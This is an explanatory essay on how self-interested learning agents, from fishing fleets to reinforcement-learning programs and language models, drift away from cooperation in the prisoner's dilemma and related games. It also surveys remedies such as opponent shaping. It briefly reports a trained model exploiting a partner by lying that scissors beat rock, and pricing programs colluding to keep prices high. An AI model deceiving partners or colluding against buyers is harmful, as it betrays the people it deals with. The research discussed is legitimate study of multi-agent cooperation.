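# How optimising agents with limited rationality drift away from cooperation

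## The prisoner's dilemma, bounded rationality and the meaning of drift

Agents that each try to improve their own results can leave a cooperative arrangement one step at a time and finish with less than they had at the start. Drift here means predictable movement away from a cooperative outcome, produced by agents who follow their own payoffs as best they can and don't intend the loss. Game theorists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists who build learning programs have each proposed mechanisms for it. One possible cause is what evolutionary theorists call neutral drift, a random change in how common equally successful strategies are.

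Halibut fishermen in the North Pacific faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Regulators set a yearly limit on the total catch and closed the season once the fleet reached it. By 1961 the regular season had grown longer, in part because the industry ran a voluntary "lay-up programme", according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The number of licensed vessels then rose from 497 in 1975 to 1,204 in 1977 and 1,462 in 1981, with another 2,000 to 4,000 small boats outside the licensing system, and the season closed earlier each year. Other boats would catch any fish an owner left in the water, so each owner could get a larger share by adding gear and working faster. All the owners could reason this way, but the total catch stayed at the limit the regulators had set.

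*Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* (Knapp, 1997) describes how, for most of the decade before 1995, thousands of boats caught Alaska's entire annual halibut quota in two or three 24-hour openings. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that fishermen and regulators agreed 100 good boats, or 200 at most, could have done the job, but the fishermen could not agree on a quota for each boat. The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission attributed the shrinking seasons to growing fishing effort under open access, and noted the danger to small vessels when an opening fell in bad weather. In 1995 the government gave individual owners fixed shares of the catch. Prices rose, and deaths and rescue calls fell sharply.

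About a third of the quota holders in Knapp's survey had a clearly negative view of the new system. Of those with more than 50,000 pounds of quota, 85% were positive, while 52% of those with less than 1,000 pounds were negative. Many of the complaints were about the size or fairness of the shares. So the claim that the race left all the fishermen worse off is only roughly true. We need a model to find a case where everyone clearly loses.

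### The game and its payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and payoffs that depend on the combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves a player's aims. Those aims need not be selfish, so two charities competing for the same donors can be in a game.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on the most famous of these games at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker named it the "prisoner's dilemma" and gave it a story about two arrested accomplices, who can each stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). The table below gives the payoffs used from here on, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

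| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn them less than mutual cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

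Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) defines a Nash equilibrium as a choice of strategies from which no player can profit by deviating alone. When both players defect, a player who switches to cooperation lowers their own payoff from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

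The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument for defection requires each player to know only their own payoffs. It doesn't need game theorists' usual assumption that players are rational, know each other to be rational, know that the others know it, and so on. An agent with no foresight and no model of the other player's mind can end up with a payoff of 1 instead of 3 as easily as a perfect reasoner can.

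The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, at least in the short run, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, contrast two definitions. The psychologist Robyn Dawes included only games in which every player has a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the others do, and these strategies together produce a result that is worse for everyone than another possible result. Liebrand's looser definition also includes games such as the stag hunt, where a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate and defects only out of fear that the other will defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, both greed and fear give players a reason to defect. With the payoffs above, a player who defects out of greed gains 2 points against a cooperator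 (5 instead of 3), and one who defects out of fear gains 1 point against a defector (1 instead of 0).

### What repetition changes

Most partners meet more than once, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same two players play round after round. After each round there is a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability, that another follows. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.9 means ten rounds on average. The uncertainty about when the game ends matters because players who knew which round was last could reason backwards from it to defecting in every round.

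In a repeated game, a strategy is a complete plan for how to respond to whatever has happened so far. Three simple strategies recur throughout the literature. Always-cooperate cooperates in every round, always-defect defects in every round, and tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between submitted programs, the second against entrants who all had the results of the first. Later researchers have rated it less highly. When one group split Axelrod's original field into small pools, with a final between the pool winners, the programs he had ranked second and sixth did considerably better than tit-for-tat.

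Success in a tournament depends on who else has entered. Whether two tit-for-tat players have any reason to change their ways is a separate matter, and one that a short calculation can settle. Consider a player whose partner uses tit-for-tat. The partner's next move depends only on the player's own last move, so there are just two rivals to steady cooperation: defecting for good, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Later rounds count only with the probability that the game gets that far, which gives these expected totals:

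- Cooperating throughout earns 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting throughout earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
- Alternating, with a defection first, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − δ²).

Cooperation does at least as well as permanent defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternation when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 2/3. Both conditions must hold, so with these payoffs a pair of tit-for-tat players is in Nash equilibrium exactly when the continuation probability δ is at least 2/3, or equivalently when the game has an expected length of at least three rounds.

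| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Cooperate throughout | Defect throughout | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

In the row for 0.6, cooperation appears safe if tit-for-tat is compared only with permanent defection, but a partner would gain more by alternating between defection and cooperation than by always cooperating.

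This equilibrium has a weakness even above the threshold. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. Tit-for-tat requires the other to retaliate, which starts an alternation worth 5/(1 − δ²) to the retaliator, whereas overlooking the slip would restore steady cooperation worth 3/(1 − δ). By the comparison just made, forgiving gives the higher payoff when δ is above 2/3, so a calculating player would rather not carry out the threat that keeps its partner cooperating. Tit-for-tat is therefore not, in general, subgame perfect, meaning that the two strategies are best replies to each other along the expected path of play but not after every possible history.

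Like tit-for-tat, always-defect can be an equilibrium. It is one at every value of δ, because cooperating with someone who never cooperates earns 0 instead of 1. García and van Veelen explain that, by the folk theorem, when δ is large enough players can reach in equilibrium any pair of payoffs that gives each of them at least what mutual defection would. For example, two players might cooperate in every round, in half the rounds or in none, and defect together in the rest, averaging 3, 2 or 1 point each. Each of these patterns can be an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not by itself make it likely.

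"Leaving cooperation" means different things in the one-shot and repeated games. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation is only a cooperative outcome, a pattern of play in which all players cooperate and do better than if all defected. Nothing sustains it, because a player can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a cooperator. In the repeated game, the same pattern can come from a cooperative equilibrium, a set of strategies that produces cooperation and from which no single player gains by departing. Players who leave that equilibrium have made a mistake, misjudged the partner or the future, or changed strategy in a way that did not lower their payoff at the time. An observer may not be able to tell from the play whether cooperation is an equilibrium. Two always-cooperate players each score 3 every round, as do two tit-for-tat players, but a newcomer who always defects would get 5 every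 round against an always-cooperate player and only once against a tit-for-tat player.

The classical theory allows many equilibria but does not explain how players settle on one or move from one to another. Fatima and colleagues give this as one reason researchers turned to models of agents who learn. They add that people sometimes cooperate where the theory predicts defection, and that players of limited rationality may be unable to do the reasoning it assumes.

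### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. Classical choice requires an organism to attach a definite payoff to each outcome, rank all the outcomes, and know either which outcome each action brings or how probable each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. In chess, eight moves a side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, far too many to consider, but a rough trial with two positions suggested that a player looking only for clearly won positions could manage by examining fewer than 100.

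In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) repeats a definition from his earlier work, that "rationality is bounded when it falls short of omniscience". People do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. Instead, they search and stop at the first option that meets their aspiration level, which Simon called satisficing. Somebody selling a house, for example, may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Aspirations change with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce, so an outcome that satisfies an agent today may disappoint it later.

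Simon's decision makers have reasons for what they do, although the economist Gary Becker applied the word "irrational" to any departure from maximising utility. Their reasons are local, based on the part of a problem they understand. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two heads appeared to agree about the programme's aims and neither seemed to be seeking more power, yet they quarrelled continually over whether to spend on maintenance or on play supervision. Neither could measure what an extra dollar achieved on either side, so each judged by the part he understood. One saw the playgrounds as green space, and the other saw them as places for children to play under guidance. Agents often respond to a stand-in payoff of this sort, chosen because they can observe it.

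The term now covers many accounts that depart from perfect rationality in different ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. This breadth complicates the study of drift, because different limits on rationality affect cooperation differently.

Short foresight, for example, can make defection look better even when the game itself is unchanged. Discounting future payoffs has the same mathematical effect as lowering the continuation probability, so the two factors multiply. If a game continues with probability 0.9 but its two players give each further round half the weight of the one before it, they choose as if δ were 0.45. Against a tit-for-tat partner, permanent defection then looks worth 5.8 and cooperation 5.5, which reverses the result of the calculation above.

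An agent needs very little memory to reciprocate. Theorists often model limited memory with finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and tit-for-tat needs only two states. Axelrod once evolved strategies that could use only the last three rounds. Each strategy had to specify a move for 70 situations, including the shorter histories at the start of a game, so 2⁷⁰ strategies were possible. An agent with no memory, however, cannot respond to a defection, so it can only cooperate unconditionally, defect unconditionally or mix the two at random.

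An agent with noisy choice usually takes the action it judges better but sometimes takes the other. A single slip between two tit-for-tat players starts the alternation described earlier, in which each averages 2.5 instead of 3 until another slip interrupts it. Agents who learn by trial and error may not know the payoff table. They repeat actions that have brought good payoffs and drop those that haven't, but past payoffs can be a poor guide when the other player is learning too.

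Finally, an agent may have a wrong model of the others. An agent that has seen a tit-for-tat partner cooperate twenty times in a row may conclude that this partner always cooperates. Constant defection would earn 5 in every round if that were true, but against tit-for-tat it earns 5 once and then 1 in each later round. The agent will therefore leave a cooperative equilibrium because it believes defection earns more, even if it has a long memory, patience and faultless arithmetic.

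Real learning rules mix these limits. Fatima and colleagues sort the rules into three families. In evolutionary learning, strategies that earn more become more common in a population. In reinforcement learning, each agent learns by trial and error. In best-reply learning, each agent forecasts the others' next move from their past play and chooses the best answer to that forecast. Best-reply learning can go wrong when an agent's model of the others is wrong, a problem that evolutionary learning avoids because it uses no such model.

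### Four conditions for drift

A fall in cooperation counts as drift when four things are true of it.

1. Play starts at or near a cooperative outcome.
2. Each agent follows a rule that responds to its own payoff, as far as the agent can perceive it.
3. Someone who knows the rule and the game can predict the direction of the movement, though perhaps not its timing.
4. No agent aims at the collective loss.

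The requirement about starting points excludes groups that never cooperated. The requirement about payoffs excludes, among other things, a program that defects because of a coding error. The requirement about aims excludes sabotage and spite, even when they lead to the same outcome.

Two players with short foresight give a simple example of drift that meets all four conditions. Both begin by cooperating, which earns them 3 points each. From time to time, one of them reconsiders and picks whichever move would have earned more against the other's last move. Suppose Ann reconsiders first. Defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, so she defects, which leaves Ben with 0. When Ben reconsiders, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so he defects too, and both now earn 1. Neither will go back, because cooperating alone earns 0. Each player changed moves once and gained by it, Ann by 2 points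 and Ben by 1. But Ann's change lowered Ben's payoff by 3 and Ben's lowered Ann's by 4, so both end up 2 points below where they began. The outcome is the same if Ben reconsiders first.

If the two players instead start from mutual cooperation and each toss a coin every round to decide what to do, their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25. The fall is predictable and neither player wants it, but it is not drift, because a coin toss does not respond to payoffs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator drops from 5 to 2, Ann never takes her first step, since 2 is less than 3, but the coin-tossers go on exactly as before.

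The halibut race fits the definition fairly well, although some of the extra effort may have come from newcomers who had never taken part in the earlier restraint. The evidence on payoffs is good, because the authorities in effect ran the same check in 1995, when they gave each owner a fixed share of the catch. Owners could no longer catch more by reaching the fish before other boats, and the season then ran from March to November.

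## Learners that treat the other players as fixed

Ann and Ben each switched from cooperating to defecting in one step. Most learning programs change more gradually. They keep a probability for each action and raise the probability of whichever has been earning more. Such a program is an independent learner if it updates on its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment. A few lines of algebra show why two independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma also end up defecting.

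### Two players without memory

Suppose one player cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y, and neither remembers earlier rounds. Weighting the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 by how often each outcome occurs gives the first player an expected payoff of

3xy + 0·x(1 − y) + 5(1 − x)y + 1·(1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

An independent learner adjusts x, its probability of cooperating, according to how its expected payoff changes with x when y, its partner's probability of cooperating, is held fixed. Defecting gains the learner 2 points if the partner cooperates (greed) and 1 point if the partner defects (fear), so the average gain is 2y + (1 − y), or 1 + y. The slope of the learner's payoff in x is therefore −1 − y, which is negative for every y, so the learner lowers x. The second player's slope is −1 − x for the same reason, and it lowers y.

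If both players cooperate with the same probability p, each earns 1 + 3p − p², which drops steadily from 3 to 1 as p falls from 1 to 0. At p = 0.9, a small cut in a player's own cooperation raises its payoff by 1.9 per unit, while an equal cut by the other player lowers it by 4 − x, or 3.1, per unit. So if both cut their cooperation by 0.01, each gains 0.019 from its own cut and loses 0.031 from the other's, leaving it about 0.012 worse off.

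The table shows two learners that start at 0.9 and move by a tenth of their slope at each step. The last column gives the payoff a learner would get if it alone made the next cut.

| Step | Probability of cooperating | Payoff to each | Payoff from cutting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.89 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.63 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 2.33 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 2.01 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.83 |
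| 5 | 0.12 | 1.35 | 1.48 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 | none left to make |

At every step the cut would have paid if the other player had stood still.

The joint loss occurs because both updates omit the effect of one player's choice on the other's payoff. If each player counted the other's payoff as well as its own, the first player's slope would be (−1 − y) + (4 − y), or 3 − 2y. That is always at least 1, so both would climb to full cooperation.

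Knowing about the cross-effect would not be enough to keep a selfish player cooperating here. The partner will cut its cooperation anyway, and a player who foresaw this would still do better by cutting too. The cross-effect matters to a selfish player only when its choices can change what the partner does later, which requires memory.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that in any game with two players and two actions, players who follow the slope of their own payoff in very small steps either settle on a Nash equilibrium or keep moving while their average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so in that game their average payoffs approach one point each.

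Treating the other players as fixed does not always matter. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated economy in which companies choose how much to spend on preventing climate damage. A company's spending always has a better effect on all companies' combined capital than on its own. When prevention hardly works, both effects are negative and no company should spend. When it works very well, even a selfish company spends. The dilemma arises between these cases, where the group would gain from the spending but the company would not.

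### Repeated play and reciprocity

Now give the partner a memory of one round. It cooperates with some probability after the player cooperates and with another, perhaps lower, probability after the player defects. Call the difference between the two r, for reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, and a partner who ignores the player's moves has an r of 0. In a long game without discounting, a player who cooperates with probability x then has a slope of

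−1 − y + r(4 − x),

where y is now the partner's average rate of cooperation. The cross-effect has entered the player's own slope, weighted by r. Against tit-for-tat, with both sides cooperating 90% of the time, the slope is −1.9 + 3.1, or +1.2, and even a learner who thinks only of itself will cooperate more. Near full cooperation, r has to exceed 2/3. The continuation probability had to reach the same figure for tit-for-tat to be an equilibrium, because in both cases a gain of 2 now is set against a loss of 3 in the next round.

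An independent learner can cooperate if its partner reciprocates strongly enough, but partners seldom do so at the start. If a player cooperates half the time and its partner's two response probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, there is only a one in six chance that the player would gain by cooperating more. A learner also has little reason to start reciprocating itself. Reciprocating teaches the partner to cooperate, but the learner benefits only after the partner has learned, and an independent learner's update doesn't account for the partner's learning.

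The outcome therefore depends heavily on the learners' initial strategies. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin point out in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) that two selfish learners who both start as unconditional cooperators will end up defecting against each other, while two who start with tit-for-tat will keep cooperating.

Experiments with learning programs have mostly ended in defection. Sandholm and Crites (1996) ran trial-and-error learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that they tended towards constant defection. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same for learners that follow the exact slope of their long-run payoff. Each learner had five adjustable probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player received −1 per round for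 mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and over 50 runs the learners averaged −1.98. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.96, two tit-for-tat players are comfortably in equilibrium, so the learners missed an available cooperative equilibrium. One exception is the Q-learners in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), which move from constant defection to cooperation if they begin with optimistic estimates.

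Most of these learners started from random strategies, whereas drift has to start at or near a cooperative outcome. Their failure to find cooperation is therefore not quite drift, but it is good evidence about the direction in which learning changes strategies.

### Learning rules that count the other player's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a remedy called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA learner maximises the payoff it would get after the partner's next learning step, rather than its payoff against the partner's present strategy. This adds a term to the learner's update that multiplies how much its payoff depends on the partner's strategy by how much its own strategy changes the direction in which the partner learns. Researchers call this kind of learning opponent shaping because the learner accounts for how its own actions change what other agents learn.

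Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and most of the learners arrived at something like tit-for-tat. In a separate comparison, two independent learners earned −1.99 each. When one switched to LOLA and its partner did not, the one that switched raised its own payoff to −1.28, so self-interest was enough reason to adopt LOLA.

The extra term encourages cooperation only when players have memory. For the memoryless players of the first example, it equals −(4 − x), apart from the step size, so it pushes towards defection even harder than the ordinary slope does. When one player cooperates more, the other's gain from defecting, 1 + x, rises, and the other learns to defect faster. A player without memory cannot make its cooperation conditional on its partner's past moves, so it cannot steer its partner towards cooperation.

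LOLA also has weaknesses. Each learner assumes the other is an ordinary independent learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each learner expects to shape the other without adapting in turn. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), pairs that looked a few learning steps ahead cooperated, but looking many steps ahead produced a strategy that extorted unfair cooperation from an independent learner. LOLA also needs access to the partner's internal parameters. In a coin-collecting game, Foerster and colleagues' learners picked up coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80% of the time with that access and about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour.

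Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper route to much the same end. Their method uses the advantage of a move, meaning how much better it turned out than the player's average prospects in that situation. Ordinary learning makes a move more probable if its advantage to the player is positive. Duque and colleagues assumed that the partner also seeks its own return and favours moves in proportion to the exponential of their expected return. The player can then influence the partner by changing what the partner's moves are worth. Working this through, they replaced the player's advantage A¹ at time t with

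A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ.

Here A² is the partner's advantage, γ discounts the past, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets is a running score of how well the player has done recently. The term favours moves that are good for the partner when the score is positive and bad for the partner when it is negative, so the player returns good treatment and punishes bad.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the player and +3 for the partner, and βγ is 0.45. With a running score of +2, the total is −1 + (0.45 × 2 × 3) = +1.7, so cooperation becomes more likely. With a score of −2, the total is −3.7, so cooperation becomes less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, learners trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection therefore remains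 an equilibrium, and the method can help only by steering learners away before they reach it.

### Language models trained against each other

Small programs that start from random play have no cooperative habits to lose. Large language models may have some, from human text and from earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether those habits survive. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four to eight billion parameters, in three games of ten rounds each:

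- The repeated prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. The researchers labelled the moves A and B and left out the game's name, since the models had probably read about it.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. If the players together ask for more than there is, they share in proportion to what they asked for.
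- In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making their proposals.

In Trust-and-Split, players who both demand all the coins get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they always let all the coins go to the player who values them more, they average 50.

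The training method was multi-agent GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model plays a group of complete games with the same random deals. For each turn, the method compares the player's reward from then on with the average in the other games of the group, and makes the turn's wording more probable if the reward was higher. The same model plays both sides, but each side's update counts only that side's reward. In the memoryless game, both players would therefore always share one p. Their joint payoff would rise with p, but every update would follow the −1 − p part and push p down.

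In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with average rewards above the greedy level of 1, then fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above greedy play for a while before collapsing. Llama and Gemma began those games with low rewards and went straight to greedy strategies, so those runs don't count as drift. By the end, models in Split No-Comm were bidding the maximum even for items they valued less than the other player did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

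Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' rewards, which directly restores the omitted cross-effect. These models cooperated almost perfectly with each other in Trust-and-Split. The table gives the average reward of the model named in each row.

| | Partner trained on summed rewards | Partner trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
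| Trained on its own reward | 50.6 | 27.5 |

These payoffs themselves form a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish model paired with a cooperator gains only 0.7 more than it would from mutual cooperation, but a cooperator paired with a selfish model gets 10 less than it would by being selfish too. Nearly all the incentive to defect therefore comes from avoiding that loss, and a model trained to maximise the total payoff has no protection against a partner that isn't.

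Summing rewards may also stop working in larger groups. In the climate simulation, Duque and colleagues found that learners with summed rewards could no longer find the best joint outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. The researchers suspect each learner's contribution becomes too hard to pick out of the total.

### Testing the diagnosis

If omitting the cross-effect makes the models greedy, then adding a term for the partner's response should stop them, and removing it should make them greedy again. Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and compared results with and without this term. They also removed, one at a time, the store of older model versions that served as extra opponents and the comparison between games with the same deals. Each figure is an average reward over three runs.

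| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| No older opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between matched games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Removing the Advantage Alignment term lowered rewards to about the greedy level in all three games, while each of the other components was essential in only one. This strongly supports the diagnosis, but the term could in principle have helped just by adding an early bias towards cooperation. Duque and colleagues showed in the climate paper that Advantage Alignment can begin with such a bias. If the player's estimates of its future rewards lag behind its improving play, its advantages come out too high on average, the running score is usually positive, and the method behaves for a while like training on summed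 rewards. That explanation fits Piche and colleagues' runs poorly, because they used no learned estimates and their comparison between matched games makes the advantages in each group average exactly zero.

The trained models also seem to reciprocate rather than being kind to everyone. In Trust-and-Split they earned 26.2 against selfish models, which earned 30.0, so they gave away far less than the models trained on summed rewards did. They took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

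In perhaps the most telling test, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment models and trained a new model against them with the ordinary selfish method, and the new model learned to cooperate. When they trained a selfish model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with fixed weights and set to low reasoning effort, the selfish model learned to exploit its opponent, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The learning rule was the same both times, and the result depended on the partner's reciprocity, as the slope containing r would predict.

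The remedy is unreliable. In the main experiments 2 of 8 runs still turned greedy, and the training curves show two such runs in each of the bargaining games and one unstable run in the prisoner's dilemma. The cause was partly technical, since in the failing runs the probabilities used to generate text diverged from those used in training, and the models began to ignore the required format. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo, a model from another family, all three runs broke down. They had also chosen β for each game as the smallest value that reliably kept the models from turning greedy, so the success rate is partly due to tuning.

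### Many partners instead of one

Opponent shaping changes the learning rule, whereas McAvoy and colleagues kept the rule selfish and changed how learners were paired. They simulated 1,000 learners with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs and random initial strategies that could respond to the previous round. At each step, the learners played in pairs for an average of 10,000 rounds, then each adjusted its strategy slightly to increase its own payoff, without considering any other learner's payoff or learning. When the pairs were permanent, average payoffs fell close to 1, although a few pairs learned to cooperate. When everyone drew a new partner at random before each step, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3, the highest average the game allows.

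Cooperation recovers because of a minority of reciprocators. Early on, most partners do not reward cooperation, so most learners drift towards defection, but some strategies close to tit-for-tat survive. Once defection is common, these reciprocators do better by cooperating and forgiving a little more, which gives everyone who meets them a reason to cooperate. The slope containing r helps explain the recovery, because near full cooperation a partner's r has to exceed 2/3 for more cooperation to raise the learner's payoff, but near full defection 1/4 is enough. In a permanent pair, a learner whose partner has stopped reciprocating never meets anyone else who might give it a reason to cooperate.

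McAvoy and colleagues describe several limits to this result. Small groups may not reach the good outcome, and a population in which everyone always defects at the start cannot leave that state, however often partners change. In the battle of the sexes, a game where two players want to do the same thing but disagree about what, permanent pairs did well but the mixed population did badly. The learners could also compute their slopes exactly, although a version that tried nearby strategies and kept the better ones gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma.

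Variety among partners can help in another way. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained independent learners that could use the whole history of a 100-round game. Half their games were against another learner and half against fixed strategies picked at random, and nobody told them which they were facing. The learners came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the learners who their opponent was, both sides ended up defecting.

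Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to varied opponents, which force a learner to work out what it is facing and adapt during the game. An adaptable player is open to extortion, in which its partner makes cooperation the player's best reply but keeps the larger share. When two learners try to extort each other, they push each other towards cooperation. In separate tests, a new learner learned to extort one that was no longer being trained but could still adapt during the game, and two extorters became more cooperative when they were then trained together.

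These two studies show that leaving out the cross-effect threatens cooperation when a learner trains against one partner, or against copies of itself, and the partner's reciprocity is weak or fades, but that independent learners do not always fail to cooperate.

### The argument about "solipsistic" superintelligence

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism of single-agent training well beyond small games. They call an approach to AI solipsistic if it assumes that the environment does not depend on what the system does, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents are patterns to predict rather than players who will respond. They find these assumptions throughout current practice, from training on fixed collections of text to scoring on fixed tests. They argue that a very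 capable system built this way is unlikely to be cooperative. By cooperation they mean the process through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which is much broader than choosing a move in a dilemma.

Their formal argument splits the effect of a change in strategy into a direct part, with everyone else held fixed, and an indirect part, through the others' adaptation. If the others' response is harmful and strong enough, a change that looks like an improvement when judged on past data makes the real result worse. They call this self-undermining. The slope for repeated play has the same two parts, since a cut in cooperation gains 1 + y directly and loses r(4 − x) through the partner's response.

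With memoryless players, however, r is zero and neither player undermines itself. Each player's cut benefits that player whatever the other does, but both end up worse off because both make cuts. A developer who checked only whether a system's own gains survived other agents' responses could therefore miss this collective loss.

The word "unlikely" is also too strong for the argument. The proof gives conditions under which self-undermining must occur, but doesn't show how often they hold. In one of the paper's examples, pricing programs that learn independently cooperate with each other to keep prices above the competitive level, at the buyers' expense. This is bad for society, so it fits the paper's broad definition, but it suggests that such systems can sustain cooperation among themselves. Piche and colleagues provide better support, because their models stopped cooperating under ordinary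 training.

Trivedi and colleagues respond to the objection that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems. They argue that selection favours cooperation when partners meet repeatedly, can identify each other and can build reputations, but that AI systems often deal with each other anonymously. This reply is too strong as it stands, because McAvoy's learners reached full cooperation without reputations. But each of their encounters lasted thousands of rounds, which gave partners plenty of time to reward or punish each other. Two purchasing programs making a single anonymous transaction would have no time to do this.

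Another objection is that adaptation by other agents is only a harder prediction problem, which a more capable system will eventually solve. Trivedi and colleagues respond that past data cannot cover reactions to an unreleased system, and that other agents will react to the predictions themselves. LOLA gives the objection modest support, since its learners predict a partner's next learning step and end up cooperating. But they do this best with access to the partner's internal parameters, and Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages during training. Rival companies would have to share that information for their systems to learn this way.

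## Trial-and-error learners whose cooperation lasts a long time and then ends

Learners that follow the slope of their payoff can calculate what they would earn by cooperating slightly less. Many learning programs can't, because they learn what an action earns only by taking it. A program that nearly always cooperates therefore learns very little about defection. In a game where defection always earns more, two such programs can cooperate for millions of rounds before they start to defect.

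### Q-learning and the logit choice rule

Q-learning is a standard method of learning by trial and error. The learner keeps one number for each action, called a Q-value, which estimates the total payoff from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. After each round it updates the value of the action it took:

new Q = old Q + α · (r + γ · max Q − old Q).

Here r is the payoff just received, γ is the discount factor, max Q is the larger of the learner's current estimates, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learner adds a fraction α of that difference to the estimate. Suppose α is 0.01, γ is 0.8 and both actions have an estimated value of 10. If the learner cooperates and earns 3, the new evidence is worth 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so the estimate for cooperating rises to 10.01. The estimate for defecting stays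 at 10 because the learner did not defect.

A learner that always took the action with the higher value might never discover that the other was better. The logit rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, makes it take better-looking actions more often without ever ruling out the rest. With two actions, the probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + exp((Q_D − Q_C) / T)),

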